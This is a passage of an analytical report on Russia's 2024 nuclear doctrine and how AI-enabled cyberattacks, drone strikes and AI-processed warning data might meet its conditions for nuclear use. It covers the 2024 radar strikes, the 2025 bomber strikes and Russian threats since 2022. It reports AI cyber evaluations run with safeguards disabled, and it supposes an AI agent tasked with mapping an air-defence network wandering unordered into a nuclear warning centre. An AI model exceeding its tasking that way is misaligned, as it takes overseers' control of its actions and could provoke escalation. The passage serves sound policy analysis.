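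If AI-guided drones helped an army seize and hold part of Russia, the 2024 text would give Moscow a ground for nuclear use that the 2020 text did not. If AI helped destroy the power grid without any loss of territory, Russia would have to rely on the clause's reference to sovereignty, where the 2024 text added less.

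## Attacks on nuclear command and early warning

The command clause, paragraph 19(c) of the 2024 text, fits AI better than any other condition for nuclear use. It covers an adversary's actions against facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, and it mentions no type of weapon, so either a cyberattack or a missile strike could meet it. The 2020 text contains the same sentence, so the clause predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and the AI models that can now break into computer networks.

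Experts disagreed from the start about how much the clause covers. Sokov (2020), in *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, took it to mean a conventional strike in which American precision weapons destroy missile launchers and command centres. He thought that scenario far-fetched and questioned its inclusion. Six weeks later, Stefanovich (2020), in *Russia's Basic Principles and the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, read the clause as covering interference of any kind, and reported a wide consensus among Russian experts that it includes cyber threats. Sokov may be right about the attack the drafters feared most, but the Russian wording isn't limited to physical force, which supports Stefanovich's reading.

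The clause resembles American policy. The 2018 US nuclear policy review counted attacks on nuclear forces, their command and their warning systems as significant strategic attacks, even if non-nuclear. The arms control project Deep Cuts infers that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack on its nuclear command system.

### What the clause requires

Stefanovich's list of the facilities Russia needs for a nuclear response includes government and military command posts, early-warning systems, the system for directing nuclear forces in battle, and those forces' infrastructure.

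The Russian sentence refers to facilities whose loss would disrupt a response, so the condition depends on the importance of the target rather than the damage done. On a strict reading, even an unsuccessful attack on such a facility could qualify. A drone that only broke the windows of the main command post could meet the condition, while a missile that flattened an army barracks would not.

Whether a facility is important enough to fall within the clause depends on how Russia plans to respond to an attack. Russia can't do without its warning radars if it intends to launch before enemy warheads land, but it needs them much less if it intends to absorb the attack and fire whatever survives. Sokov thinks too little of the arsenal would survive for Russia to wait, which would put the radars well within the clause. Sidharth Kaushal expects a shift towards silo-based missiles, which would make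 the radars even more important. Backup systems make individual facilities less important. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Soviet Perimeter system as passing launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker if contact with the leadership is lost. If it still works that way, losing the Kremlin's command post might not stop a response.

The clause doesn't cover an ability that the United States has not used. An American AI model that could enter a Russian launch network doesn't affect the network until somebody uses it, and a satellite that photographs missile launchers doesn't affect them. The command clause also refers to an "adversary", while paragraph 15, on military dangers, refers to a "potential adversary". The difference suggests that the clause concerns hostile action that has already begun.

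The table applies the clause to a series of hypothetical American steps.

| What the United States does | Effect on a Russian facility | Does it meet the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Builds AI that could enter the launch network | None | No |
| Uses AI to find launchers in satellite images | None | No |
| Enters the network and copies files | Slight | Unclear |
| Leaves software there that could cut communications later | The network changes but still works | Arguably |
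| Cuts communications | The network fails | Yes, if Russia needs it for a response |
| Feeds false data to a warning centre | The centre runs but misleads its officers | Yes, if Russia needs it for a response |

### AI and cyberattack in late 2026

AI models became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the British government's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14%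 to 63% on easy challenges involving real software and hardware, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security reviewers had checked the network's design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

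The attack in the test was easier because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The model's usual safeguards would not reassure Moscow, since the American government could presumably get a version without them. The lack of a security team matters more, because a nuclear power has strong reason to watch its launch network closely.

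A simulated company network is also a limited guide to a military one, because companies mostly run commercial software, which AI models can learn about from public sources. Karasev (2020), in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, explains that purpose-built military systems are harder to attack because they usually have closed designs and no connection to public networks, and often have very old components. An attack powerful enough to provoke nuclear retaliation would take a team of specialists a long time to prepare, using models of the target system. Karasev cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, cost $100 million to develop. AI could make such software cheaper to write, but an attacker would still need to know how the secret system worked. The attack would also have to succeed the first time, because a failed attempt could alert Russia.

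Isolated systems can still be attacked, as Iran's nuclear facilities were. Karasev notes that modernising old equipment can introduce new weaknesses, and that Russia's missile forces planned to move entirely to digital communications by 2020. American auditors found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all major US weapons programmes that went through operational tests between 2012 and 2017. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) concludes that no nuclear state can assume that the digital parts of its command and warning systems are uncompromised.

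The Zero Energy result may therefore affect Russian suspicions more than Russian networks. If a communications link to a missile division had failed during a crisis a few years ago, the officers on duty might have looked first for a broken cable. Now they would have more reason to suspect an American AI system. The command clause applies only if an adversary really caused the failure, and the officers might have only minutes to find out whether one did.

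### Espionage and shared systems

Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which strategists call entanglement. A radar that detects nuclear missiles may also detect conventional ones, and one satellite may carry orders to both a tank brigade and a missile division. An enemy that attacks such a system to win a conventional battle also weakens the victim's nuclear forces, perhaps without meaning to, and the victim can't tell from the damage whether that was the intention.

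Espionage can cause the same confusion. Stefanovich notes that nearly identical software can collect information from a system or attack it. A Russian engineer who found American software in a warning network might be unable to tell which it was for. Even if it had only copied files so far, its owners might be able to use the same access to disable the network an hour later.

AI could make such discoveries more common. Suppose American officers tell an AI agent to map a Russian air-defence network that shares a connection with a nuclear warning centre. The agent might follow that connection into the centre even though no American had decided to spy on nuclear forces. Washington could truthfully deny having ordered it, but Moscow would have little reason to believe the denial.

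Russia might also blame the wrong country for an attack. Karasev warns that attackers can pose as someone else and that existing methods cannot trace an attack quickly and accurately, which is especially dangerous for a state that plans to launch on warning. He adds that even a small country could become a great cyber power. If capable AI costs $50 a run, more countries and criminal groups could afford to attempt such attacks.

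Stefanovich proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers identify the parts of their nuclear systems where interference might lead to nuclear retaliation. This would make accidental provocation less likely, but an enemy could use a precise list to choose targets. A state might prefer to name broad categories, such as warning satellites, without revealing which communications links it depends on.

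### The radar strikes of May 2024

On the night of 22–23 May 2024, a Ukrainian drone hit the early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. The station has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometres, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of them. Within days, Ukraine also sent drones against a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-controlled territory. Images showed signs of fire around that site but no damage to the radar.

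A Ukrainian intelligence source said that the Armavir and Orsk radar stations both monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton, 2024) calls Armavir an "entangled" radar because it could probably detect some of the ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. But it covered only a small part of the war zone, and the missiles got through easily while it was working. Orsk is too far away to have helped Russian forces in Ukraine, so Moscow could more easily interpret an attack on it as an attempt to weaken Russia's nuclear defences.

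These strikes raised the question of whether they met the command clause in the 2020 text, which was then in force. Acton wrote that they were exactly the circumstance for which the doctrine allowed nuclear use. He also thought they had probably not hurt the warning system much, because it has some redundancy. That makes it doubtful that they met the clause, because in the Russian original the loss of the facility has to disrupt a response, and losing one of several radars probably would not. Losing every radar that faced in one direction might, and if AI-guided drones reached them all within the same hour, Russia would have no time to cover the gap.

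Russia was slow to comment. The first official figure to acknowledge the strikes was Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, who speculated on 25 May that the United States had known about them or even directed them. On 3 June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the response might be asymmetrical and that the United States would feel the consequences, according to Report's *Ryabkov warns of asymmetric response to Ukraine’s attacks on Russia’s military targets* (2024). Three days later, Acton saw no sign that Russia had responded. Washington told Kyiv that it was concerned.

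Russia suspected American involvement when Ukraine attacked with its own drones, but the 2020 doctrine had no joint-attack clause to cite. If Ukraine carried out a similar strike today using American software to choose the route, Moscow could cite that clause, now paragraph 11, as well as paragraph 19(c).

Acton advised taking the Russian threat "seriously rather than literally". He thought nuclear use was unlikely because it would be far out of proportion to the attack. But if Russia expected to lose more radars, it might make nuclear threats or put its forces on higher alert to discourage further strikes. It might also be more likely to launch on a false or misread warning if it believed that Washington could destroy its forces before Russia detected the attack.

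### The bomber strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from cargo trucks near Russian air bases, in an operation called Spider's Web. It had planned the attack for 18 months and smuggled the drones into Russia. The drones struck four bases, one of them in Irkutsk, Siberia. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, the drones located and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft.

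Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34% of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles. NATO estimated that 10 to 13 aircraft were completely destroyed (Fratsyvir, *Russia's nuclear deterrent against US not 'significantly' affected by Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*). Euromaidan Press, citing Reuters, reported that American officials thought about 10 were destroyed and up to 20 hit. In early satellite images and videos, CSIS counted at least eight damaged or destroyed Tu-95 bombers and three Tu-22M3s at two of the bases, and two radar aircraft at another.

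CSIS's conclusion that the strikes met the command clause seems too strong. Russia has about 65 bombers for strategic nuclear missions, and air-launched weapons make up 586 of its 2,832 strategic warheads. If each bomber accounts for an equal share of those weapons, losing eight Tu-95s would remove about 72 warheads, or 2.5% of the total. Even if Russia had lost every bomber, it would still have had 2,246 warheads for its land-based missiles and submarines. The official English version translates the Russian word *sryv* as "disrupt", but the word usually means that something fails outright, and a response with 97% of the warheads has not failed.

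Ryabkov's public statements support this narrower reading. He said that the aircraft would be repaired, according to *Russia Confirms Aircraft Damaged in Ukraine’s June 1 Drone Attack* (2025). On 11 June he said that Russia's nuclear deterrent against the United States "has not suffered significant damage". He had obvious reasons to play down an embarrassing loss. But by claiming that its nuclear forces can respond as well as before, the Russian government has in effect denied that the attack met the condition in paragraph 19(c).

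Paragraph 19(e), the condition on massed air attack, fits the operation badly for a different reason. It requires the weapons to cross the Russian border after launch, but these drones had crossed it as cargo and took off inside Russia. The drafters evidently imagined an attack from abroad that Russian radars would detect as it approached.

Ryabkov also urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman accused the West of supporting the attack. Putin told Trump he would respond. On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, and American officials expected a further attack with several kinds of weapons, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider’s Web yet to come* (2025). CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

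### Missile warnings and "reliable data"

Paragraph 19(a), the condition on ballistic missiles, requires "reliable data" about a launch. The 2024 text does not define "reliable". In 2020 Sokov asked what protection Russia had against mistakes, and cited two false alarms. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight as American missiles, and in 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket.

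A very accurate warning system can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. A system that examines 1,000 puzzling signals a year and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack would raise a false alarm about once a century. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, false alarms would be ten times as common as attacks, and an alarm would have only about a 9% chance of being genuine.

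A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable. If it confirms every real attack but only one false alarm in 1,000, an alarm from both sensors is 99% likely to be genuine. Russia has both satellites and ground radars for this reason. Destroying the radars would leave officers with satellite alarms that are only 9% likely to be genuine, so damage to Russia's warning system is dangerous for the United States too.

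AI could make the data more or less reliable. Karasev thinks better analysis of sensor data could reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, and faster processing would give officers more time to think. But if the same AI model interpreted both the satellite and radar data, one flaw could make both appear to show an attack. The two sensors would no longer be independent, and the 99% could fall most of the way back to 9%. Karasev also notes that very small changes to an image can completely change how a recognition system classifies it, so an enemy or a third party might be able to cause such an error on purpose.

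In a crisis, Russian leaders might put the chance of an attack at one in ten instead of one in 1,000. By the same calculation, a single sensor's alarm would then be 91% likely to be genuine. They would be right to take it more seriously if their estimate was sound. But if they had overestimated the danger, perhaps because they feared American AI, they would also overestimate the chance that the alarm was genuine.

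Shorter flight times leave less time to check a warning. Sokov warned that hypersonic missiles might force Russia to decide whether to launch at the first signal, and thought Russia might automate that decision further. Karasev quotes the researchers Altmann and Sauer, who argue that when strategic stability is at risk, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

Paragraph 19(a) could lead to nuclear use without any American attack. If a faulty AI system convinced Russia's president that missiles were on their way, he would believe that the paragraph's condition had been met. He would learn otherwise only when nothing landed, and by then Russia might already have launched its own missiles.

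### Massed air attack

Sokov also asked in 2020 why the Russian conditions covered only ballistic missiles, since the Soviet Union had treated a massed launch of cruise missiles as a trigger too. Paragraph 19(e) added cruise missiles and drones in 2024. It doesn't require the weapons to carry nuclear warheads or to cause any damage.

The war in Ukraine has made "massive" harder to define. On the night of 26 October 2026, Russia shot down 117 drones over the Voronezh region, more than 70 of them over the city of Voronezh, according to the regional governor, quoted in Meduza's *Two killed, 17 injured in Ukrainian drone and missile strikes* (2026). Ukraine also fired missiles. Later that day, The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drone Barrage Kills At Least 3 in Voronezh* (2026) put the number of injured at 29. Most people would call this a large air attack across the border. But Moscow could hardly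 call 117 an extraordinary number, because Russia had sent 472 drones against Ukraine in one night before the bomber strikes.

Slow drones give Russia more time than missiles do. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone takes five hours to fly 900 kilometres, so officers can count the incoming objects and see where they are going. Identifying them is harder. If an AI system sent 1,000 drones across the border at 40 places at once, with 30 cruise missiles among them, and changed their routes as Russia shot some down, each air-defence unit would see only part of the attack. Russian software might mistake decoys for missiles or fail to detect the real missiles. If the attack came from a nuclear power, Russia would also have to judge whether any of the missiles carried nuclear warheads. Sokov raised the same question about missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

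A drone swarm's targets would affect Russia's ability to retaliate more than the number of drones would. Several hundred drones aimed at oil refineries might meet paragraph 19(e) but leave every nuclear missile ready to fire. Twenty drones that destroyed the warning radars facing one direction would be too few to count as massive, but they could meet the command clause.

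## What Russia's conduct since 2022 shows

Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in its war against Ukraine, although Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, counts well over a hundred nuclear threats since February 2022. This record shows whether officials kept their threats within the published doctrine, and how Putin acted when an attack arguably met one of its conditions for nuclear use. It cannot prove those conditions right or wrong, because meeting one only makes nuclear use possible. Russia would contradict the doctrine only by using a nuclear weapon when no condition applied.

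Counting threats does little to answer either question, because a count gives a senator's outburst the same weight as an order to the missile forces. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) argues that analysts should separate serious threats from noise meant to stir up anxiety. The table lists only the main episodes.

| Episode | Condition arguably met | What Russia did |
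|---|---|---|
| Start of the invasion, February 2022 | None | Raised the readiness of its nuclear forces |
| Annexations and retreat, autumn 2022 | None, unless losing annexed land endangered the state | Made threats, then gave up the city of Kherson |
| Ukrainian troops in Kursk, from August 2024 | None at first; from November 2024, the critical-threat clause | Fought with conventional forces |
| ATACMS strikes, November 2024 | Paragraph 19(a), if read literally | Fired an Oreshnik missile without a nuclear warhead |
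| Dispute over Kaliningrad, autumn 2026 | None, since NATO had not cut the region off | Warned NATO that it might use nuclear weapons |

### The first year of the war

On 24 February 2022 Putin threatened anyone who got in Russia's way with consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered the strategic nuclear forces to a higher degree of readiness. Nobody had attacked Russia, so no condition in the 2020 text applied. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, thinks Putin was asserting that a nuclear power has special rights. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the order. NATO stayed out of the fighting, but Joe Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to Ukraine before the invasion began, so the order may have changed little.

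Alarm about Russian nuclear use was greatest in autumn 2022. Russia's army was retreating when Putin annexed four Ukrainian regions and pledged to protect them with all available means. On 6 October, Biden said the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, *Deter and Divide*, 2023). On 18 October, Podvig wrote in The Moscow Times that Western intelligence agencies had seen no sign of Russia deploying nuclear weapons, but that they would probably not detect a decision to use them.

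Russian troops left the city of Kherson on 11 November 2022, six weeks after Putin had declared it part of Russia. Russia did not say that the Ukrainian advance on the city threatened the existence of the Russian state, as it would have done if losing annexed land were really such a threat.

Russia was also under diplomatic pressure. At a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August, its delegates had to stress that Russia would use nuclear weapons only against a threat to its existence. China, India and Germany spoke publicly against any nuclear use. On 2 November, Russia's Foreign Ministry said that the country's doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation". Two weeks later, G20 leaders in Bali declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

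### Kursk and the Oreshnik

By spring 2024 the Kremlin wanted its warnings to be taken more seriously, so it announced exercises with tactical nuclear weapons, which have a shorter range and are meant for use within a military theatre. Meduza's *Russia's tactical nuke drills are Putin's latest effort to restore fear* (2024) reports that decision-makers had rejected a tactical nuclear strike as a way to restore respect for Russia's red lines. It interprets the drills as a hint that Moscow might treat attacks deeper inside Russia as grounds for nuclear use under the existing doctrine.

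When Ukrainian troops entered the Kursk region in August 2024, the 2020 text still required a threat to the state's existence. Putin replaced that test in November, while the fighting in Kursk was still going on, so the incursion arguably met the new test on the day it took effect. Russia kept fighting there with conventional forces and announced in April 2025 that it had retaken the region.

In an interview published on 4 May 2025, Putin said there had been "no need" to use nuclear weapons and that he hoped there would be none. According to Savenko, Putin considered the forces Russia already had sufficient to reach its goals. Putin thus gave a military reason for his restraint and did not say that the doctrine prohibited nuclear use. Andrei Pinchuk, a colonel who wrote for the Russian outlet Tsargrad, thinks that the fighting in Kursk and the strikes on Russian military sites did give Moscow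 grounds to consider using nuclear weapons.

Russia answered the ATACMS strike on Bryansk more visibly. On 21 November 2024 it fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin said on television that Russia was testing the missile in combat in response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles. He claimed the right to strike military sites in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against Russia.

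About half an hour before the launch, Russia notified Washington through the two governments' nuclear risk reduction channel. Moscow fired the nuclear-capable missile to frighten the West, but it took care that American officers would not mistake the launch for a nuclear attack. Ukraine kept using ATACMS against targets in Russia, and Russia did not carry out its threat against the countries that supplied the missiles.

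### Warnings in 2025 and 2026

Russia responded only with conventional force to the strikes on its bombers in June 2025, as it had to those on its warning radars a year earlier. In October 2025, Washington was considering giving Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles. Putin said that Ukraine could not use them without American personnel and that supplying them would begin a "qualitatively new stage of escalation", according to ThePrint's *Putin quotes on paper tigers, Trump, NATO and Ukraine* (2025). He had made the same argument about Western missiles in 2024. Trump did not send the Tomahawks that autumn, though he also said the United States needed them itself.

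The most explicit threat came in September 2026 and concerned Kaliningrad. Moscow told NATO in a diplomatic note that it would be ready to use its entire arsenal, "including nuclear weapons", against "any attempt aimed at isolating the Kaliningrad Region". *Russia sends nuclear warning to NATO as tensions rise in the Baltic* (Bayer and Trevelyan, 2026) reports that the note also mentioned possible Russian strikes on decision-making centres in NATO countries at the very start of a conflict. The Russian embassy in Ireland accused Europe's political elite of playing a dangerous game, according to TASS's *Russian Embassy warns Moscow ready to use nuclear weapons to defend Kaliningrad*.

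Dmitry Peskov said that Russian documents provide for such a response to a blockade, the news channel Moskva 24 reported on 30 September. The 2024 text does not say this directly. Paragraph 15 lists the isolation of Russian territory as a military danger, but no condition in paragraph 19 mentions it. Peskov could still defend his claim indirectly, since the UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes a naval blockade, warships carry conventional weapons, and cutting off a region might critically threaten Russia's territorial integrity. But Lithuania could isolate Kaliningrad by land without using weapons, by closing a railway and some roads. The note's "any attempt" seems to include that, which would be a very broad interpretation of the doctrine.

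Putin was more careful the next day at the Valdai Club, an annual meeting of Russian and foreign experts. He said a "direct attack" on Kaliningrad or perhaps other territory would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using all of Russia's weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through a Dangerous Moment* (2026). He pointed out that a Foreign Ministry statement had not specifically mentioned nuclear weapons and said Moscow would decide which weapons to use, the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The note to NATO had mentioned nuclear weapons. Even so, a direct attack is much closer to the conditions in the 2024 text than "any attempt" at isolation.

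In the same speech, Putin said nobody could be sure that the great powers would never use nuclear weapons. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he recalled the saying that a gun on the wall at the start of a play must eventually go off, and added that "we must" keep this in mind and avoid it. In Kommersant, the Russian foreign policy scholar Dmitry Suslov welcomed the speech as a badly needed strengthening of nuclear deterrence. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) concludes that Putin does not want a nuclear war but threatens one to coerce others. The two readings are compatible, since even a threat meant to prevent a war has to sound as if Russia would carry it out.

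On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Putin, Xi and Trump reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", Blinova reports. Their joint declaration also promised further dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xi proposed eventually eliminating nuclear weapons, and Trump replied that it is "very hard" to give them up. The statement about nuclear war is a poor guide to what Russia will do next, because Russia and the other four recognised nuclear powers issued the same words on 3 January 2022, eight weeks before Putin raised the readiness of his nuclear forces.

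### Whether the doctrine restrained the threats

Podvig argues that Russia's published conditions limited the threats it could credibly make. In his account, Russian officials who wanted to calm other governments in 2022 denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and cited the doctrine as proof. Critics could then check each new threat against it. Some Russian officials suggested that Western aid might turn the war into a threat to Russia's existence. This was not credible, because Russia had started the war and could avoid defeat by stopping it and withdrawing its troops.

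Podvig treats the annexations as an attempt to escape this limit by presenting the loss of occupied land as a threat to the state. The attempt failed because hardly any country, even among Russia's supporters, recognised the annexations. He takes the 2024 revision as evidence that the leadership understood the weakness of the old wording.

The same revision also counts against Podvig's argument, because a limit that Putin can remove by decree will not last long once he finds it inconvenient. Podvig doubts that the new wording made a nuclear threat over the annexed regions any more convincing, but that doubt does not extend to threats over land that everyone recognises as Russian. He wrote his article earlier in 2026 and does not discuss the Kaliningrad note, in which Russian officials cited the doctrine but claimed more than its text supports.

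Podvig's evidence shows what officials said better than it shows why Russia held back. In *Escalation in the War in Ukraine*, a RAND study, Frederick, Cozad and Stark (2023) name three likely restraints on Russian escalation: NATO's military power and how it would probably respond, the reaction of other countries, above all China, and Moscow's belief that it could reach its goals without escalating further. They do not include doctrine. Podvig could answer that doctrine mattered because it influenced the second restraint, by giving China and India a standard of Russia's own to hold it to. But Putin's explanation in May 2025 comes closest to the third.

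### Red lines on the battlefield

Starchak thinks only the battlefield in Ukraine shows where Russia's red lines are. When the 2024 doctrine appeared, Ukraine was holding part of Kursk and trying to retake land that Moscow had annexed. He expects this gap between Russia's words and conduct to encourage its enemies to test how much territory they can seize before Moscow calls the threat critical. The lower Russia sets its threshold, the harder it is to convince anyone that the threshold is real. He writes that the decision to use nuclear weapons ultimately depends on Putin, not on a document.

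The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* similarly describes nuclear use as Putin's decision alone, "regardless of doctrine", and as highly unlikely in Ukraine. But the service thinks Russia is revising its doctrine as part of preparations for using tactical nuclear weapons more flexibly in a long confrontation with the West.

This view explains Kursk well, but it relies on a biased sample of red lines, because Western governments chose which ones to test. They usually moved in small steps, from artillery to tanks, then to ATACMS missiles and F-16 fighters. They did not send their armies to fight Russia, so the war cannot show whether Putin would have defended that line.

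Analysts also disagree about how much the threats achieved. Reif (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War*, says they had three aims: to keep the West from intervening, to limit its support for Kyiv, and to make Ukraine capitulate. Ukraine did not capitulate, but CNA (2025) credits the threats with deterring the West from joining the war directly.

The dispute is mostly about whether Russia's nuclear threats limited the supply of weapons to Ukraine. Giles (2023), in *Russian nuclear intimidation*, found that Russia had achieved "substantial success" in constraining Western help, and that Western leaders had openly cited the nuclear danger as their reason. By autumn 2024, CISAC's *How credible is Russia's evolving nuclear doctrine?* found that the threats had slowed decisions on weapons without preventing them. CNA likewise finds that Russia failed to stop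 the flow of arms. Podvig goes further and says that nuclear weapons were not an effective means of coercion. That seems too strong if, as Giles argues, the threats delayed weapons that Ukraine needed. But the threats did not have to match the doctrine closely to cause delays. Washington hesitated in 2022, when the doctrine allowed nuclear use only in the direst circumstances, and in November 2024 it let Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia even though Putin had already announced a looser doctrine.

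### Karaganov and the restoration of fear

Sergey Karaganov argues that the steady growth of Western aid to Ukraine shows the West has stopped fearing Russia's arsenal. His 2023 proposal to lower the nuclear threshold included limited nuclear strikes on Western Europe. CNA's *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024) describes a wide debate among Russian experts on whether their country's nuclear signals are still credible and what might make them credible.

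He developed the idea in an October 2024 report with Dmitri Trenin and Sergei Avakyants, a former admiral. According to CEPA, they argue that Russia can prevent a much larger nuclear war only if it is visibly willing to fight a small one, and that refusing to use the weapons is therefore immoral. Their ladder of escalation starts with conventional strikes on a NATO country, then moves to demonstrative nuclear explosions away from NATO territory, and then to strikes on military bases overseas. Trenin wants to keep channels to Washington open throughout, so that American leaders understand that "the nuclear bullet is in the revolver".

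Ivan Timofeev, the director of RIAC, objects that a demonstrative strike would expose Russia to retaliation, might strengthen the West's resolve, and could drive away the partners Russia needs. Fyodor Lukyanov, another Moscow foreign policy expert, adds that nobody knows how escalation would go once it began, and prefers to rely on the moderate deterrence Russia already has. The RAND study found that Russian escalation up to 2023 had largely hardened Ukrainian and NATO opposition, which supports Timofeev's point about Western resolve. Karaganov himself conceded in 2024, as Podvig notes, that Russia would have to explain any nuclear use to the "World Majority", meaning the countries outside the West.

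Putin has adopted part of this programme. He lowered the published threshold for nuclear use and fired the Oreshnik, but so far he has not taken the programme's first step of escalation, a conventional strike on a NATO country. The note on Kaliningrad moved closer to Karaganov's position in words, with a threat of such strikes from the outset of a conflict.

Ian Anthony's October 2026 study for the Swedish agency FOI, which Delaryd summarises, suggests that the argument in Moscow is not over. Moscow expected the war in Ukraine to be a local one that it could win without nuclear weapons, not a regional war against NATO members. But Russia failed to defeat Ukraine and now increasingly describes the war as a struggle with Europe or the whole West, which blurs the line between a local and a regional war. China's arsenal is also growing fast, and keeping up would be slow and expensive for Russia.

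Anthony infers from Russia's circumstances that a serious internal debate is under way about what nuclear weapons are for. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on knowledge of what officials tell each other. He expects Moscow to create uncertainty through rhetoric and military exercises as well as published documents. The note to NATO and Putin's milder version a day later could be a deliberate attempt to confuse opponents, but an undecided government could easily produce the same mixed signals.

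### A war Russia could leave

Podvig's point about withdrawal also limits what we can learn from the war about an American technological advantage. Russia could always have avoided defeat in Ukraine by withdrawing. But if a Russian president came to believe that the United States would soon be able to destroy his arsenal before he could use it, withdrawing would not remove that threat, because his missile launchers would be no harder to find.

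The restraints in the RAND study would be weaker if Russia feared an attack on its nuclear forces. NATO's military power would do less to deter Putin from a nuclear strike if he thought an attack was coming anyway. China, which has its own reasons to fear a disarming strike, might judge Russia less harshly for using nuclear weapons to prevent one than for using them to hold Kherson. And Russia would believe it could reach its goals without escalating only as long as it saw another way to protect its deterrent. CISAC's article says Russia is unlikely to use nuclear weapons in response to missile strikes on its military sites, but would "almost certainly" do so if the West mounted a concerted attack on its nuclear forces.

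The attacks on Russia's radars and bombers were the closest the war came to threatening its nuclear deterrent. Moscow did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it had lost only a small part of its warning system and arsenal, and Ukraine could not have followed up with a disarming strike. Stulberg worries that, over time, repeated small attacks on strategic forces could persuade Moscow that its position will only get worse, and that the accumulated losses might then seem to justify the risks of a preventive nuclear attack on a non-nuclear opponent. He expects the pressure to grow as Russia's neighbours acquire cheap, autonomous long-range missiles. Paragraph 19 of the 2024 doctrine does not include prevention among its conditions for nuclear use.

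The number of test cases is also small. Ukraine arguably met one of the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use about five times, with the radar strikes, the occupation of Kursk, the ATACMS launches, the bomber strikes and the largest drone raids. If there had been a one-in-ten chance each time, independently of the others, that Putin would use a nuclear weapon, there would still have been a 59% chance that he never did. The record is therefore good evidence that Putin does not use nuclear weapons whenever the doctrine allows it, but it cannot rule out a risk of that size, which most people would find intolerable.

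Putin's reasoning about Kaliningrad is another reason not to assume that the restraint would carry over. He said that NATO's European members have about 300 million people and great economic and military potential, and that Russia would have to use its "competitive advantages" because it would have few other means of resisting them. He was describing a response to a direct attack, but the reason he gave was Russia's weakness, whereas he had explained his restraint in Ukraine by saying that Russia was strong enough without nuclear weapons.

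## An AI lead without an attack

An American lead in AI might give Moscow no attack to cite, unlike Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers. The United States, or an ally such as Britain, could develop AI that designs weapons, plans campaigns and searches satellite images far better than any rival, and then attack nobody. Russia would be weaker, perhaps permanently, even though all its launchers, radars and power stations still worked. Under the 2024 text, such a lead is at most a military danger, which Russia may try to deter but which does not permit nuclear use. Russian leaders might still threaten force if they feared for their country.

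### AI and the list of dangers

Most of the military dangers in paragraph 15 of the 2024 text are weapons or visible military activity. The list covers an American AI lead only through the weapons it helps to build or guide.

| What the American lead produces | Entry in paragraph 15 |
|---|---|
| A more capable general AI model | None |
| Cheaper missile interceptors in large numbers | Missile defence (15b), and also 15(d) if they are in orbit |
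| Better armed drones | Unmanned combat vehicles (15b) |
| Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images | None |
| Tools for breaking into computer networks | None |

The list does not include tracking software or hacking tools, although they could do more than most of the listed weapons to stop Russia from retaliating. It also does not include satellites that only take pictures. The United States could learn where most of Russia's mobile launchers are without creating any danger that the paragraph names.

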